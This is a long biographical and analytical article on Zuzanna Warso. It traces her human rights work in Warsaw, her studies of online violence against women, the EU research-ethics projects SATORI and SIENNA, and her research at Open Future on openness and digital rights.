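# Zuzanna Warso: from human rights law to director of research at Open Future

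## Legal training and human rights work in Warsaw

Zuzanna Warso is a Polish human rights lawyer and the director of research at Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy. In 2011 she joined the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights (HFHR) in Warsaw, where she worked for more than eight years. While there she qualified as an attorney and worked on SATORI and SIENNA, two EU-funded projects on the ethics of research and technology. Since 2019 she has also monitored the ethics of research projects as an independent expert for the European Commission. She later joined Open Future. According to European Forum Alpbach's *Zuzanna Warso*, a speaker's page for the forum's 2026 programme, she now focuses on the European Union's industrial policy for AI. According to IViR's *Z. Warso*, she is also a member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, through which civil society, academia and industry advise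 on how the Union carries out its AI law.

The European Commission uses the EU's multi-year research funding programmes to pay universities, companies and non-governmental organisations for joint projects. The open movement consists of organisations and activists who want knowledge, culture, data and software to be free to use and share. The EU adopted the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence, in 2024 and is applying it in stages.

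### Education and the bar

Warso graduated from the University of Warsaw's Faculty of Law and Administration and also earned a degree there in English philology, according to Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Zuzanna Warso*, a contributor's note from her time as a trainee attorney. Open Future's *Zuzanna Warso*, the fullest biography, lists a PhD in international law and an MA in English studies, both from the same university. MozFest's *Zuzanna Warso* lists the MA as American literature, which may be a narrower name for the same degree. Tech Policy Press' *Zuzanna Warso* lists the doctorate as European law, but most of the other notes give international law.

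None of these notes gives the subject of her thesis or the year of her degree. The authors' page of a 2017 report she co-wrote and her entry in a 2018 conference booklet both introduce her as an attorney and mention no doctorate, although both publications give other people's doctoral titles. She had the PhD by the time Open Future published *Meet Zuzanna Warso, the new Director of Research*. The two omissions are weak evidence, but together they suggest that she finished the doctorate after working in human rights for some years.

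Warso passed the bar exam in April 2017, after about six years at HFHR. In Poland, a law graduate who wants to become an *adwokat*, an attorney with full rights to appear in court, normally serves an apprenticeship with a regional bar association and then takes a state exam.

From March 2016 until May 2017, Warso was vice-president of the Human Rights Section of the Warsaw Bar Association, and she was still an apprentice for all but the last weeks of her term. She also joined the women's rights group of the Polish Bar Council, the national body of the attorneys' profession. It is unclear whether she still belongs to the group, because PublicSpaces' *Zuzanna Warso*, a conference note from 2025, lists her as a current member, while Open Future describes her membership in the past tense.

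In 2013, according to Open Future, Warso received a scholarship from the Robert Bosch Foundation and Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, and joined FAM Frauenakademie München, a Munich institute for research on women and gender. In 2017 she won a Marshall Memorial Fellowship, the main leadership programme of the German Marshall Fund of the United States, a foundation for transatlantic relations.

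### The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights

HFHR was founded in 1989, the year communist rule ended in Poland, and is among the country's oldest and largest human rights organisations. Its staff comment on draft laws, intervene in individual cases and teach people about their rights. They give legal help to Poles and foreigners, partly through a programme for precedent cases, in which a lawyer takes on one person's dispute hoping for a ruling that will help others in the same position. The Foundation has held consultative status with the United Nations Economic and Social Council since 2007. It also runs WATCH DOCS, an annual human rights film festival.

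A lawyer at such an organisation may spend more time on research and advocacy than in court. Małgorzata Szuleka, who joined in 2009, has run studies of access to justice, children's rights and support for crime victims, some with the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to Legal Dialogue's *Malgorzata Szuleka*. When Poland's constitutional crisis began in 2015, she started documenting attacks on the courts and other independent institutions. Just Security's *Małgorzata Szuleka* describes this work as a point of reference for foreign media. Joanna Smętek, who joined in 2012, coordinated research on criminal justice and the right to a fair trial.

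Warso joined HFHR in 2011 and studied how new technologies and scientific progress affect human rights, according to her entry in *Technologia dla wyzwań globalnych* (2018), the Villa Decius Association's booklet for a human rights conference in Kraków. She coordinated the Foundation's part in European research projects on those questions. She also worked on women's rights, and her best-documented work of the period, a study of online abuse, combined both fields.

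### Violence against women online

In March 2016, Warso published an article in the Polish weekly *Kultura Liberalna* on the abuse of women on the internet. *Cyberprzemoc wobec kobiet* ("Cyber-violence against women") (Smętek and Warso, 2017) followed late the next year. It was longer and combined interviews with an analysis of Polish law and of the rules of Facebook and Twitter. HFHR's partner in the project was the Warsaw office of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German green foundation. The two lawyers wrote the report together, but Warso alone signed the introduction, so it is the most reliable guide to her own view.

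She starts there from a remark by one of the women interviewed, who compared resisting online attacks to fighting the weather. Warso reasons that if abuse were like weather, every attempt to prevent it would fail. She traces the belief that it is natural to an outdated picture of the internet as a place outside ordinary social norms. She counters that people once dismissed sexual harassment at work as innocent flirtation and treated domestic violence as a family's private business, but the law now recognises both as discrimination and violence against women. She expects online abuse to follow the same course once people stop thinking of it as natural.

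To justify calling verbal attacks online "violence", Smętek and Warso borrow a World Health Organization definition that covers the deliberate use of power, including power that causes psychological harm. They therefore have to show that an online attacker holds power over the target, even though in principle anyone can post a comment and anyone can answer it. They argue that this equality is only apparent because attacks are public and take little effort, attackers are often anonymous and rarely punished, and users with the same hostile views can gather in one place without ever having to face the person they abuse. A general tolerance of sexism adds to the attackers' advantage, and the target has to do all the work of blocking, reporting and coping.

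To call the violence gender-based they need a further step, because men suffer online abuse as well. The standard they apply is that violence is gender-based if it affects women disproportionately, or if a woman suffers it because she is a woman. For the first they cite several sets of figures:

- Women made up 70 percent of the harassment cases that the American organisation Working to Halt Online Abuse documented between 2000 and 2013.
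- In a 2006 experiment at the University of Maryland, chat accounts with female names drew 100 sexual or threatening messages a day, against 25 for ambiguous names and 3.7 for male ones.
- A 2014 study by the Polish foundation Feminoteka found that 37 percent of schoolgirls and 25 percent of schoolboys had experienced online violence.
- Polish court statistics for 2016 on the crime of recording or publishing intimate images without consent show 83 female victims and 15 male ones.

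The figures all point in the same direction, but they measure different things, and the American cases are only those that reached one organisation. The gap among Polish pupils is also much smaller than the gap in the chat experiment. The argument relies more on the content of the attacks, much of which fits the definition of sexual harassment in Polish law. That definition covers unwanted verbal conduct of a sexual nature, or relating to a person's sex, that violates dignity. Poland is a party to the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women, which obliges the state to act against sexual harassment, and Smętek and Warso see no reason to exempt harassment sent by private message.

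The evidence on content comes from 18 in-depth interviews with politicians, journalists, bloggers, artists and activists. The team chose women who were publicly active online and had already been attacked there, so the study cannot show how common such attacks are. Nearly all the interviewees had degrees, lived in large cities and were fairly well off. Smętek and Warso acknowledge these limits and call the study a first step. Amnesty International's *Wyniki badania cyberprzemocy wobec kobiet w Polsce* (2017), a survey from the same month, gives a better idea of scale. In it, 17 percent of Polish women reported at least one experience of online violence, as did 24 percent of those aged 18 to 34.

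Women in public life described online abuse as almost a daily routine in the interviews. Subjects such as migration and women's rights brought more abuse, but the messages often had little to do with what the woman had said. They attacked her looks, her intelligence, her private life or her right to speak on the subject. Warso concluded in the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights' *Cyber-violence against women in HFHR’s report* that the attackers had no interest in rebutting the women's arguments and wanted "to silence them once and for all". In some cases they partly succeeded, as some interviewees censored themselves or published less for a time and a few changed occupation.

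The journalists among them added an economic explanation. Editors at online portals wanted them to reply to hostile commenters and to illustrate articles with their own photographs, because quarrels brought clicks, which attracted advertisers. Several politicians were convinced that parties paid people to post abuse, and one guessed that 70 percent of the abuse politicians receive is paid for, while admitting that nobody would ever confirm it. The journalists are better witnesses because they were describing their own working conditions. Smętek and Warso conclude from both groups' accounts that some of the politicians and media companies whose help would be needed to stop the abuse benefit from it, at least in the short run.

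The report gives two replies to the obvious objection that measures against online abuse threaten free speech. One is legal: under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in existing law, serves one of the aims listed in the article, such as protecting the rights of others, and is necessary in a democratic society. A measure that meets all three conditions is by definition not an excessive limit on speech. This is correct but settles little, because the hard cases are those where people disagree about necessity. Necessity is easy to show for a rape threat but much harder to show for a sneer about a politician's appearance that several hundred strangers repeat.

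The other reply is more interesting, and the interviews support it. Smętek and Warso distinguish the value of free speech to the individual, who develops by expressing herself, from its value to a democracy, which needs open debate. Abuse that drives women to censor themselves damages both, so a state that does nothing is not neutral towards speech either. The argument does not settle who should decide what content is removed. Smętek and Warso concede that private companies act as lawmakers when they set the limits of speech, that automated moderation may misread context, and that heavy duties on platforms could push smaller firms out of the market, but they do not explore these problems further.

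The rules of Facebook and Twitter already covered every kind of abuse in the study, but the women found reporting slow or useless, and most just deleted messages and blocked the senders. Few went to the police, and even fewer sued. Some officers took the reports seriously, while others dismissed them. Smętek and Warso put much of their hope in training for police and prosecutors and in public education, because legal remedies mostly come after the harm is done.

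HFHR presented the findings at two meetings in Warsaw in December 2017, one for experts and one at the WATCH DOCS festival. Warso and Gert Röhrborn reported on the meetings in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *No-(wo)man's-land* (2018), which mostly relays what the participants proposed. Participants wanted internet companies to keep user data for longer, because it was often gone by the time police asked for it. They also suggested that anyone who contests a report of illegal content should have to reveal their identity, so that the person who made the report could take them to court. They wanted prosecutors to make more use of their existing power to take over private complaints, such as those for insult, when the motive is discriminatory. The first two ideas would take some privacy from all users, including women who rely on anonymity for their safety, and the article does not discuss this.

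In Poland, Spurek (2024) called the study pioneering in *Cyberprzemoc wobec kobiet. Nowa twarz starego problemu* and reused its figure of 70 percent. Sylwia Spurek already had a connection to the study, having sat on the festival panel in 2017 as Deputy Human Rights Commissioner.

### Science, technology and rights

Warso's other line of work at HFHR had a longer history, which she sketched in her contribution to the Villa Decius Association booklet. Until recently, she writes, lawmakers concerned with human rights in research focused almost entirely on biology and medicine. The central rule, that participants must give informed consent, was a response to the abuses of science during the Second World War. Later rules, especially in genetics, were meant to steer research away from violations that had not yet happened.

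She then gives reasons why this inheritance no longer fits. Medical researchers increasingly work with personal data or biological samples collected earlier, so there may be no experiment at which to ask participants for consent. Violations can also occur in fields such as computer science, which had no comparable tradition of review. The boundaries between disciplines are fading, as in bioinformatics, and so is the boundary between science and technology, because a study is now often one stage in developing a product. Many people also believe that the law cannot keep pace with technology. In her Kraków talk, she asked how to guarantee respect for human rights under these conditions. The printed summary contains no answer, but by then she was already working on the question with European partners in SIENNA.

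## EU-funded projects on the ethics of research and technology

Warso worked on SATORI, a European project about research ethics, before SIENNA began. Both projects dealt with ethics assessment, which means reviewing a research or innovation project, before or while it runs, for harm to participants, society or rights.

### How ethics assessment works

Many researchers first encounter ethics assessment through a committee at their own university or hospital. The rules are strictest in medicine. Germany's professional code for physicians requires them to consult an ethics committee before any research on patients, according to an article from the German science news service idw about the committee at the Technical University of Munich. In other fields, the pressure to seek approval comes mainly from funders and journals. The Munich committee approves 80 to 90 percent of submissions in the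 first round.

The European Commission runs a separate ethics procedure for projects it funds. Fernandez-Ranada's *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2025) sets out the order of steps in Horizon Europe, the funding programme for 2021 to 2027. Every applicant submits a self-assessment with the proposal, going through a list of possible issues, such as human participants, personal data, animals or AI, and explaining how the team will handle those that apply. After scientific evaluators rank the proposals, ethics experts screen those on the main and reserve lists. Small companies that apply to the Eurostars programme also start with a similar self-assessment, according to Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2025).

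The screeners read the whole proposal as well as the self-assessment, so an applicant cannot escape a question by leaving a box unticked. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe ethics screening* gives the possible outcomes:

- Ethics clearance, if the proposal raises no ethical issues or already deals with them properly.
- Conditional clearance, if the issues are neither serious nor complex but the experts advise appointing an ethics adviser or board, or a check while the project runs.
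- A full ethics assessment, if the issues are serious or complex.

The experts' conditions become obligations under the grant. Under the regulation that set up Horizon Europe, the Commission must reject or end a project it finds ethically unacceptable.

Anyone can register as an expert in the Commission's database, though most of those the Commission selects come from EU member states and associated countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2021). A project, by contrast, appoints its own ethics adviser, who must be independent, free of conflicts of interest and external to both the project and its host institution. However, the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) also says that the applicants' universities and partners may be able to suggest candidates. The adviser's independence therefore depends partly on the good faith of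 the people under review.

### SATORI

SATORI aimed to develop a common European framework for this kind of review that universities, companies, funders and national ethics committees could use in every scientific field. It ran from January 2014 to September 2017. *Periodic Report Summary 3*, on CORDIS, the Commission's database of funded research, gives 17 partners from 13 European countries. HFHR's announcement that it had joined the project gives 16, perhaps because the Foundation did not count itself.

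In the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights' announcement, *HFHR’s new project*, Warso explained that the partners would first take stock of existing practice, including the institutions that assess research, the law that governs them and the influence of globalisation, and then try to improve it. She also argued that research ethics includes access to results and the proper treatment of participants, as well as accuracy and the absence of fabricated data or plagiarism. The project would also try to forecast how scientific results would affect society.

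This wider definition helps to explain why a human rights organisation took part. Fabrication and plagiarism are mostly offences against other scientists, and universities can deal with them internally. The matters Warso added affect people outside the laboratory, who have rights of their own. HFHR's announcement accordingly places the project between the freedom of scientific research and everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of science. (It attributes the second right to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The right is actually in the companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights.)

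The inventory and comparison took up most of the first 18 months and filled 47 reports. The partners found that approaches differed widely between fields, organisations and countries, and that assessors in different places learned little from one another, although the same themes kept coming up.

Over the next 18 months, the partners turned this material into a framework. HFHR explained in *Does EU Scientific Research Follow Ethical Standards?*, published by Liberties, that it combined general standards with tools for particular fields and types of organisation. The partners recommended ways to set up and run an ethics committee, listed ethical principles for different fields, and advised universities, funders, companies and civil society groups on how to organise their own reviews. They also designed an ethical impact assessment, which uses foresight methods to anticipate what a project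 may lead to. Of all the recommendations, this comes closest to Warso's point about social effects. It is also probably the hardest to apply, because judging a technology's long-term effects involves more guesswork than checking a consent form.

The partners spent the last nine months on testing, policy recommendations and publicity. Two partners had left during the project, which set the work back by several months, and some reports were late. SATORI also led to a voluntary pre-standard for ethics assessment, agreed through the European standards body CEN, which the partners called the first in the world. They reported that the University of Twente was using it as a model for reorganising its ethics committees, but Twente had coordinated SATORI, so this is weak evidence of wider influence.

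CORDIS credits these results to the consortium and names no individual researchers, so it is hard to tell how much of the work was Warso's. SIENNA's reports name their contributors, often section by section, and show much more clearly what she did.

### SIENNA and the legal method

SIENNA ran from October 2017 to March 2021 and cost €3,996,787.50, according to CORDIS's *Stakeholder-informed ethics for new technologies with high socio-economic and human rights impact*. It covered human genomics, human enhancement, and AI and robotics. Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology at Twente, coordinated the thirteen organisations, according to 4TU.Ethics' *SIENNA*. Eleven, including HFHR, were core partners, and the other two were associates in Japan and the United States. HFHR led the work package intended to generalise the project's methods to other technologies.

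The consortium surveyed some 11,000 people in 11 countries, held citizens' panels in five and consulted hundreds of specialists and interested organisations. Brey said in CORDIS's *Placing ethics at the heart of emerging technologies* that human enhancement had needed guidelines most, because none existed. *Ethical guidance for research with a potential for human enhancement* (Erden and Brey, 2021) later supplied some. The consortium's main success was with the Commission, which was adopting its proposals on AI and human enhancement for the Horizon Europe ethics review, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. Brey expected that hundreds of research projects might use the proposals.

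Warso led the section on legal and human rights analysis in *The consortium’s methodological handbook* (Rodrigues, Broadhead and Resseguier, 2018), with contributors from Uppsala, Twente and the British company Trilateral Research. Researchers in all three technology areas were to follow the method in that section. The handbook also lists her as a reviewer of the section on public opinion research.

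Warso and her co-authors assume that nobody can settle a dispute about regulating a new technology without a fixed standard, and they propose human rights as that standard. European states have already committed themselves to these rights, which apply across branches of law such as health, employment and criminal law. The rights are also general enough to cover technologies that legislators did not foresee. Under their method, a researcher maps the technology's effects on each right, studies international, regional and EU law, and then compares national laws with those standards. Where no specific law exists, the researcher relies on general principles or reasons by analogy, for example from cosmetic surgery to other kinds of enhancement.

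The section also covers the difficulties. The same right can mean different things in different legal cultures. Also, unlike genomics and AI, which are technologies, "human enhancement" describes a purpose that almost any technology might serve.

The handbook dates from April 2018, six months before the Kraków talk in which Warso asked how to protect human rights when many people believe that law cannot keep pace with technology. Her summary for the Villa Decius Association mentions attempts to adapt old rules, such as the one on consent, and to devise new ones. The handbook's fuller answer is to start with existing rights and find out how far they reach before deciding that the law has fallen behind.

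### Human enhancement as a test of the method

Warso applied the method herself in March 2019 in *Analysis of the legal and human rights requirements for Human Enhancement Technologies* (Warso, 2019). The paper drew on a literature review by Sarah Gaskell, a colleague at HFHR, and on studies of twelve countries by SIENNA's partners. Warso wrote the Polish study.

Warso found few laws that deal explicitly with enhancement, but many that apply to it. Product liability covers enhancement devices like any other product, and courts or legislators can extend medical law to related cases. The belief that law cannot keep up is therefore only partly right. Problems tend to arise when it is unclear whether something falls within an existing legal category. In Poland, a procedure counts as medical if a medical professional carries it out, whatever its purpose. Swedish law looks at the purpose, so an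 operation to improve a healthy person's performance would normally fall outside health care. In some Swedish insurance cases, however, courts have treated a non-therapeutic procedure as health care because a professional performed it. This uncertainty concerns Warso because the classification can determine how much legal protection the person undergoing the procedure has.

Polish courts require doctors to give patients more information before they consent to a procedure with no therapeutic aim. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that consent to cosmetic surgery is valid only if the patient knows all its more or less predictable effects. All twelve countries also limit what an adult may consent to, usually by how invasive the procedure is and how acceptable society finds it. Social acceptance can outweigh invasiveness. A Polish doctor may not cause serious injury for cosmetic reasons even if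 the patient agrees, but cosmetic surgery that changes the body seriously and irreversibly can be treated as lawful because people have come to accept it.

The analysis also shows a weakness in using human rights as the fixed standard. Warso concludes that human rights law mostly favours autonomy, which would support a person's choice to be enhanced. But she reads Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on the integrity of the person, as resting on a more conservative idea of dignity, which protects the human species as such and may count against individual choice. A regulator who starts from human rights can identify the right questions and rule out some answers, such as enhancing adults without their consent, but must still choose between autonomy and this idea of dignity, which is the most disputed point.

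She argued that legislators should not adopt laws on enhancement, or amend existing ones for its sake, until they have a better way to weigh risks against benefits, because the current model leaves out some ethical and social effects. She had made a similar point about research ethics when HFHR joined SATORI. Some national laws required that benefits outweigh risks but did not specify how to measure either. In *Recommendations for the enhancement of the existing legal frameworks*, Siemaszko, Rodrigues and Slokenberga (2020) addressed the need for an assessment that goes beyond medical risk, but they also proposed changes on device safety, brain data and misleading advertising without waiting for one.

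### Her other reports and the handover to Siemaszko

Warso also co-wrote two SIENNA analyses dated 2019. *Analysis of the legal and human rights requirements for AI and robotics*, on which she is the third of three authors, compared the law in twelve countries and is the earliest of her known works to deal mainly with AI. *Analysis of the legal and human rights requirements for genomics* has four authors, including Warso.

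In August 2019 she contributed the Polish part of *Ethical Analysis of Human Genetics and Genomics* (Soulier, Niemiec and Howard, 2019). The three lead authors, all from Uppsala, openly criticised SIENNA's method for ethical analysis, which Brey had led. They doubted that it suited genomics or that they had needed it to reach their results, and they objected to its emphasis on technologies over how people use them. They did not discuss Warso's legal method.

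At the end of the project, HFHR reviewed the legal method. Warso assessed how it had worked for human enhancement. In *Report on adapting methods for legal analysis of emerging technologies*, her HFHR colleague Konrad Siemaszko (2021) found the method flexible enough for three very different fields, but so open that researchers had to make many important choices on their own. He kept the human rights perspective and added more guidance, including a warning that the absence of a dedicated law does not prove a legal gap.

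These reports help to date her departure from HFHR. Siemaszko had co-written two of the 2019 legal studies with her, so his name alone does not show that he had replaced her. But in April 2020 he reviewed *Proposal for an ethical framework for human enhancement* (Kühler, Wagner and Brey, 2020) for HFHR. Human enhancement had been her subject. By July he was leading the legal recommendations, and Warso only gave feedback on the draft about enhancement. He is also the only contributor from HFHR to *Sustainability plan* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and colleagues, 2021).

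Leaving HFHR between late 2019 and mid-2020 would fit both this sequence and the "more than eight years" in her biographies, counted from 2011. But the reports of July 2020 and March 2021 still list her under HFHR. They may give her affiliation at the time of the original research, or she may have stayed on in a smaller role. Unlike the handover of SIENNA's legal work, the end of her employment is not well documented.

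### Commission expert and adviser in Munich

Since 2019 Warso has also taken part in ethics assessment as an independent expert for the Commission. Her biographies at Open Future and IViR describe this role as monitoring, the last stage of the procedure, which follows the award of the money. Experts carry out checks or reviews during the research to see whether the team is keeping to the conditions of its grant. They might ask to see a local committee's approval or participants' signed consent forms. Neither biography names the projects she has monitored, so outsiders cannot judge the quality or effect of this work.

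In June 2019 the Technical University of Munich announced the advisory board of its new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (TUM, 2019). ITPro's *Facebook and TUM create joint AI ethics research centre* reported that Facebook had promised the institute $7.5 million over five years. The board's six members included the head of Intel Germany and a Catholic auxiliary bishop, and Warso was the only one from a human rights organisation. TUM gave the board a central role in selecting research projects, each of which had to combine engineering with social science. Because a technology company was paying, outside influence on the selection was a useful safeguard.

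The board's role now looks smaller. According to IEAI's *Governance*, a committee of three professors decides on research projects, while the board evaluates the institute's work and makes recommendations. In May 2026 the institute's website still listed Warso as a board member, but gave her affiliation as HFHR, which she had left years before. The list may be out of date, so it is poor evidence that she still serves.

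### Trilateral Research

According to OpenForum Europe's speaker note, *Zusanna [sic] Warso*, she "cooperated with Trilateral Research", where she studied the ethical and human rights challenges of new technologies, before joining Open Future. The note gives no dates, job title or project. Her current Open Future biography describes the same research but no longer mentions the company.

Trilateral was SIENNA's deputy coordinator, and Warso wrote the AI and robotics report with the Trilateral researcher Rowena Rodrigues, so "cooperated" could refer to their work together while Warso was at HFHR. However, the speaker's note mentions Trilateral separately from her years at the Foundation, which suggests a later engagement. If so, it was probably outside SIENNA, because the project's 2020 and 2021 reports name several Trilateral staff but never list her as one. A contract or a report from another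 Trilateral project would show whether she worked with Trilateral after leaving the Foundation.

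## The move to Open Future and its founders

Warso became director of research at Open Future in June 2022, according to Open Future's *Annual report 2022*. If she left HFHR by mid-2020, as the SIENNA reports suggest, there were about two years between the two jobs, and any later work for Trilateral Research would fall in that gap. Open Future had launched publicly fifteen months before she joined.

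### The foundation and its founders

Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski founded Open Future in 2020 as a Dutch foundation (*stichting*) and launched it on 5 March 2021. In its press release, Open Future (2021) promised to help European organisations campaign for open access to knowledge and culture, and to bring the open movement's principles into EU digital policy. According to Open Future's *Transparency* page, the founders make up the executive board, and Martin Senftleben and Renata Avila supervise them. Everyone works from home. In 2022 the organisation tried an office in Amsterdam's public library for three months, but gave it up because it saw no real benefit.

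Open Future gets most of its income from grants. Arcadia, the charitable fund of Lisbet Rausing and Peter Baldwin, gave €1.05 million for 2020 to 2024. The Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded, gave €210,000 for 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 added $300,000 over three years for general support. In 2022 Arcadia provided €300,000 of Open Future's €422,973 income, or about 71 percent. The Arcadia grant has since ended. Most of the newer grants fund particular projects, such as €450,000 from the EU for work on digital commons, and several are for work on AI.

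Keller, the director of policy, is a political scientist who has worked on access to knowledge and culture for more than 20 years. He previously co-directed Kennisland, an Amsterdam think tank on the knowledge economy, according to re:publica's *Paul Keller*. He is also president of COMMUNIA, a Brussels-based association that campaigns to expand the public domain, the works that anyone may use because no copyright applies.

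Tarkowski, the director of strategy, is a sociologist who advised Poland's prime minister from 2008 to 2011, according to the OECD's *Alek Tarkowski*. In *About me*, Tarkowski writes that he co-founded COMMUNIA and a Polish coalition for open education, and sits on the council of Centrum Cyfrowe, a Polish organisation that promotes openness.

Both founders therefore came from inside the open movement, unlike Warso. Keller concentrates on copyright and EU policy, Tarkowski on the movement's strategy, and Warso on research, although they often write together. Open Future's *2023 annual report* refers to "three co-directors" in a team of four, so she evidently helps manage the organisation. She does not sit on the executive board, so legal responsibility remains with the founders.

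### The Paradox of Open

In *The Paradox of Open*, the essay they published for the launch, Keller and Tarkowski (2021) look back on almost 20 years in the movement. In the early 2000s, they expected free sharing online to give everyone access to knowledge and so lead to a fairer, more democratic society. Their opponents then were publishers and entertainment companies that controlled access through copyright.

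In the full essay on Open Future's website, they cite Wikipedia, open-access academic publishing and the free software behind much of the internet as successes of openness. They found that openness does well where many people build a common resource, or where someone requires it, for instance as a condition of public funding.

Meanwhile, a few platforms took over most online sharing. A platform makes sharing easy within its own service and on its own terms, so an open licence makes little difference there. Elsewhere, anyone can use openly licensed material for any purpose, and those best equipped to exploit it gain the most. Openness therefore challenges exclusive control of information but also strengthens the companies that now dominate the internet. Keller and Tarkowski think the movement was slow to see this because the platforms had been its allies against the publishers.

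Their clearest example came later, in Open Future's *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023). Some 100 million openly licensed photographs, about a quarter of the total, had gone into datasets for training AI, and developers had used pictures of people's faces to build face recognition.

Keller and Tarkowski still support openness, but they want to manage the use of shared resources so that the public benefits and harm is avoided, to balance openness against privacy and other fundamental rights, and to build public alternatives to the platforms in Europe. These proposals are much vaguer than the diagnosis, because the essay does not settle who would manage the resources or which uses they would refuse.

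### The appointment

The concern with fundamental rights helps to explain why the founders hired Warso. In its announcement, Open Future welcomed the "new perspective on openness" she brought as a human rights lawyer and hoped she would help take its work in new directions. She was to manage all its research, which meant developing the research agenda and the fellowship programme. The founders wanted research to give policymakers and activists evidence and to help the organisation plan its next steps.

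Open Future chose its first fellow, Jan J. Zygmuntowski, in January 2022, before Warso joined. After her arrival, it published an open call in December 2022 and took on three more fellows in 2023. They studied the governance of AI, the EU's policy on internet standards, and the legal requirements for a European fund for public digital infrastructure.

### Warso's response to the essay

Warso was already working for the people who wrote the Paradox of Open when her response to it appeared. Open Future (2022) launched the collection of responses on 30 November 2022, five months after she started, and her author's note gives her title as director of research. She may have drafted the text earlier. The 2022 annual report lists eight contributors, including her.

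Warso begins *Openness and digital human rights* with what the two traditions have in common. International human rights law protects authors' interests in their work, but the same articles first guarantee everyone's right to take part in cultural life and enjoy the benefits of science. HFHR had invoked the right to benefit from science when it joined SATORI. Warso argues that intellectual property law came to favour owners unfairly, so people who campaigned for open access were also defending human rights.

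Conflict arose as the internet filled with personal data. The early movement wanted to share creative works and knowledge, but the "information resources" it talked about now include data on people and their behaviour. A photograph of someone's face can be both a creative work and personal data. Warso thinks the movement recognised this change only implicitly, which exposed it to the charge that its tools had helped make face recognition possible.

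Warso uses Karppinen and Puukko's four meanings of digital rights to work out where these rights conflict with openness. If they mean control over private information, they conflict with openness, and the two have to be weighed against each other. If they mean the state's duty to create the conditions for enjoying rights, the two can reinforce each other, now that advocates of openness are less hostile to regulation. If they mean a challenge to concentrated power, Warso's answer depends on how one defines openness. Access alone achieves little, but a movement that also deals with the harmful effects of sharing is a natural ally. She does not apply the fourth meaning, the rights that platforms grant or must respect, to openness.

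She also criticizes her own field. In SIENNA's handbook, she had proposed human rights as the fixed standard for regulating new technologies. Here she finds them inadequate because they protect individuals, while the harm from mass data collection often falls on groups. They also mainly guard against abuses of power, so they offer little guidance to anyone who wants to design a better internet. Warso hopes the open movement can provide a positive vision, and urges it to join the debate on privacy.

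She makes a good case that the open movement needs to learn from human rights. Her claim that openness can help where human rights fall short is less developed. Her main example is a proposal for sharing data in the public interest, but she does not explain how it would protect the groups the data describe.

### Bodó and Boyle

Balázs Bodó, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, where Keller and Warso are also fellows, is more sceptical of openness. In *Beyond the fetish of open*, Bodó argues that openness is a tool and that activists should stop treating it as a goal in itself. The traditional commons described by the scholar Elinor Ostrom belonged to communities that controlled who could use them. Digital activists left theirs open to all, because copying data does not use it up. Bodó replies that some users can exploit the data far better than others,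 and that this is reason enough to limit access.

His main example is web3, the attempt to rebuild the internet on blockchains. Its developers used open-source software and decentralised networks, and issued digital tokens to define a community's membership and reward contributions. But the tokens could be traded, so people speculated on membership and reputation, and in Bodó's view the whole experiment descended into fraud. This supports his claim that open technology does not guarantee a good society. It is weaker evidence against openness itself, because he attributes much of the damage to the trade in tokens.

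Warso and Bodó agree that free access is not enough. She still expects a redefined openness to offer a vision of a better internet, while he would choose the aim first and then ask whether openness is the best way to reach it.

In *Misunderestimating openness*, James Boyle, a professor at Duke University, defends openness against both the founders and the wider mood. He accepts that powerful companies benefit from open resources, but asks whether they would benefit even more from closed ones. He would rather deal with the platforms through competition law, better privacy rules and similar measures, and fears that squeezing all these causes into the open movement would distort them. He also asks how privacy suffers when a copyright owner decides to share a work. Warso's photograph is a good answer, because the photographer may own the copyright to a picture of someone else's face. Boyle could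 still reply that privacy law should deal with this. Warso also finds the existing data protection rules inadequate, so she and Boyle disagree mainly about whether the open movement should help to fix them.

In January 2023 the founders moved closer to Warso's position, writing in *Paradox of Open Redux* that digital rights had once been "something done by others" and that the two causes were now increasingly hard to separate. They discuss the contributors Boyle, Bodó and Derek Slater by name, but not Warso, and they had already raised fundamental rights in 2021, so it is hard to say how much she influenced them.

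### Asking the movement about itself

In *Shifting Tides*, Tarkowski, Janus and Warso (2023) asked whether the open movement sees itself as one movement and could agree on a common agenda. They drew on 19 in-depth interviews, held in December 2022 and January 2023, with leading figures at organisations such as Creative Commons, the Internet Archive and the Wikimedia Foundation. (The opening pages give the number as twenty, but the list of names also comes to 19.) Warso co-wrote the report, but the credits name Maria Drabczyk and Zuzanna Ciesielska-Janik of Centrum Cyfrowe as having conducted the research.

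The interviewees shared values, but most described a loose network without common goals, and some doubted that a movement existed at all. Several had come to see openness as a means to something else, often democracy, and many called the climate crisis the greatest social challenge. They worried that the movement was ageing and that Western professionals dominated it. Small organisations competed for the same money and had no time to plan together. Tarkowski and colleagues recommend a process for willing organisations to develop a shared agenda, and see joint advocacy as a promising first step.

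Interviewees' doubts that there is a single open movement are convincing because they went against Open Future's own assumption. The interview plan had interviewers say that Open Future talked about an "open movement" and ask whether the person agreed that it existed. The shift away from copyright is less certain because the team particularly wanted to speak to people who were exploring new approaches. Two of the 19 interviewees, Carolina Botero and Jeni Tennison, had also contributed responses to the founders' essay. The team acknowledges in the report that many organisations have kept to their original course.

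A companion study, *Fields of open* (Tarkowski, Keller and Warso, 2023), uses Twitter data to map how the movement's parts connect. Warso is again a co-author but is not credited with collecting or analysing the data.

### Digital rights and public spaces

Warso's own thinking is easier to see in *Digital rights revisited* (2023), which she wrote alone. She uses existing scholarship and civil society reports to ask whether rights can guide the creation of "digital public spaces", online places outside the control of companies that extract value from their users.

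She thinks campaigners have defined digital rights too narrowly, and traces this to the ideological divisions of the 1950s and 1960s. The United Nations put civil and political rights into one treaty and economic, social and cultural rights into another, in which states promised only gradual progress within their available resources. Governments neglected the second group for decades, and digital rights campaigners also concentrated on civil and political rights, especially privacy. One result, in her view, was the EU's slow response to the gig economy. The Commission did not propose a directive on platform workers until 2021, almost ten years after Uber reached Europe.

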